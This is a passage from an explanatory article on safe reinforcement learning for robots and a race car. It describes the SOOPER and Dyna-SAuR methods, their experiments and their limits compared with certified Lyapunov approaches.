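Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies on altered dynamics, then continued learning on the true simulated dynamics. The table's budgets are for undiscounted cost per episode and come from the levels marked in their plots.

| Task | Unsafe behaviour | Budget | What differed in the prior's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2, a robot among obstacles | disturbing vases, entering hazard zones | 25 | motor strength |
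| Race car | hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | 5 | no tyre forces |
| Cart-pole swing-up | cart beyond its position limits | 100 | pole length, motor strength |
| Walker | joints moving too fast | 100 | torso length, motor strength |
| Humanoid | joints beyond their limits | 100 | friction, hip motors |

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which solve the constrained problem without a guarantee during learning. Each method started from the same prior policy and had five training runs. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the budget.

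Each cost estimate is the mean of 128 trajectories, so these results concern averages. A robot in PointGoal2 could also spend 25 steps of every episode in hazard zones and still count as safe.

Wendl and colleagues trained three prior policies for PointGoal2 with different levels of caution, each assuming a different gap between simulator and reality. The policies earned different rewards at first, but SOOPER stayed within the budget and reached near-optimal reward with each of them. All three were cautious enough to be safe, so the test does not show what happens when the engineer underestimates the gap and the prior policy itself exceeds the budget.

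The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a test where the goal was half as wide as in the prior policy's training, learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when they could fall back on the prior policy for safety. A learner that started from the prior policy but used simple braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

SOOPER also worked on the cart-pole when its only observations were three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. In this setting, the model predicted the output of an image network trained with the prior policy.

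### The race car

The real car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in the motors and in the camera system that measured the car's position. The penalty for hitting a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy, so it was small for a gentle touch and quadrupled when the speed doubled. In simulation, leaving the arena incurred a penalty of 1 per step.

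The first prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over about 100 rounds of learning, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times and report the mean and standard error. For comparison, they also ran CRPO on the car, and their project page calls it an unsafe baseline.

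For the second prior policy, the researchers recorded 25,000 transitions on the real car. They describe this as roughly ten minutes of data, though at 60 steps per second it comes to about seven minutes. They trained a cautious policy on these data alone, then used SOOPER to improve it on the car. In five runs, SOOPER again stayed within the limit and reached near-optimal reward. This variant still depended indirectly on the simulator, because the policy that drove the car during the recording was trained in it.

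These are among the few tests in this field in which a policy learned on real hardware with a safety mechanism active. They cannot confirm the theorem because the car used a neural network ensemble and a chosen λ. A low average cost over five training runs also does not rule out rare, high-cost collisions.

### A safety filter trained inside the learned model

Dyna-SAuR, a method Eisele and colleagues released in April 2026, does not use a prior policy. It starts from recorded data and a definition of failure, such as a walker falling over. It also uses an ensemble, but treats uncertainty as a boundary. State-action pairs where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold form the certain set, and leaving this set counts as a failure during training.

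A filter network learns by trial and error inside the model to prevent both kinds of failure. For a single motor with actions between −1 and 1, it outputs one number. The sign determines which end of the range is permitted, and the size determines what share of the range is forbidden. An output of 0.25 permits actions from −0.5 upwards, and −0.9 permits only actions up to −0.8. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. Training also rewards outputs close to zero, so that the filter forbids no more than necessary.

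The task policy then learns with the filter attached, both in the model and on the car. The new data enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The loop is the same as in the 2017 pendulum algorithm, except that a trained filter replaces the certificate.

The filter receives a reward of 1 for every safe and certain step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for a failure. If γ = 0.99 and the filter's expected total reward is 90, the expected time until failure is at least 298 steps. Like SOOPER's budget, this bound applies to an average, and it also relies on a network's estimate of the total reward. Eisele and colleagues formulate safety over a finite horizon because their noise is unbounded. They note that safety in the model carries over to the machine only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

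Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal near its physical limits and on a walker with 17 state variables and six motors. Averaged over ten runs, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods, with at most one failure per run on the cart-pole. These counts exclude failures during the collection of the initial data. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward on the cart-pole and about as much as the best one on the walker. A similar model-based learner without a safety mechanism earned more on both. Dyna-SAuR's reward on the walker stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the certain set in many dimensions.

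SOOPER and Dyna-SAuR have not been compared on the same task, and they measure safety differently. A policy that falls in one episode out of 50 could meet SOOPER's budget, while Dyna-SAuR counts every fall. However, SOOPER has hardware results and a theorem about the true machine, although the theorem has a gap.

### Working without a certified region

Both methods evaluate their networks only at the states that occur, so neither needs a grid covering the state space. With 1,501 values for each of the walker's 17 state variables, such a grid would have about 10⁵⁴ states. Avoiding the grid lets both methods handle legged robots whose feet strike the ground, and lets SOOPER also handle camera images and a car with delayed controls.

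The drawback is that nobody can check SOOPER's safety judgement separately from the network that makes it. In the work of Li and colleagues, training may produce a faulty Lyapunov function, but a separate program then checks the function and either finds a violation or proves that there is none. If SOOPER's network underestimates the cost of an action, the car takes that action, and the error may become apparent only after a collision.

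With a certified region, an engineer also knows in advance which states the machine can recover from, after a push for instance. SOOPER can only predict the cost of following its prior policy from the new state, and that prediction is least reliable far from the data. Its ensemble changes after every episode, so an action that passed the test in one episode may fail it in the next. A low cost also doesn't imply that the machine settles at an equilibrium, since a car that circles forever in free space incurs zero cost.

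For future work, Wendl and colleagues propose constraints that hold with high probability at particular states. They also want to remove the resets between episodes, which let the car start over after a bad run.
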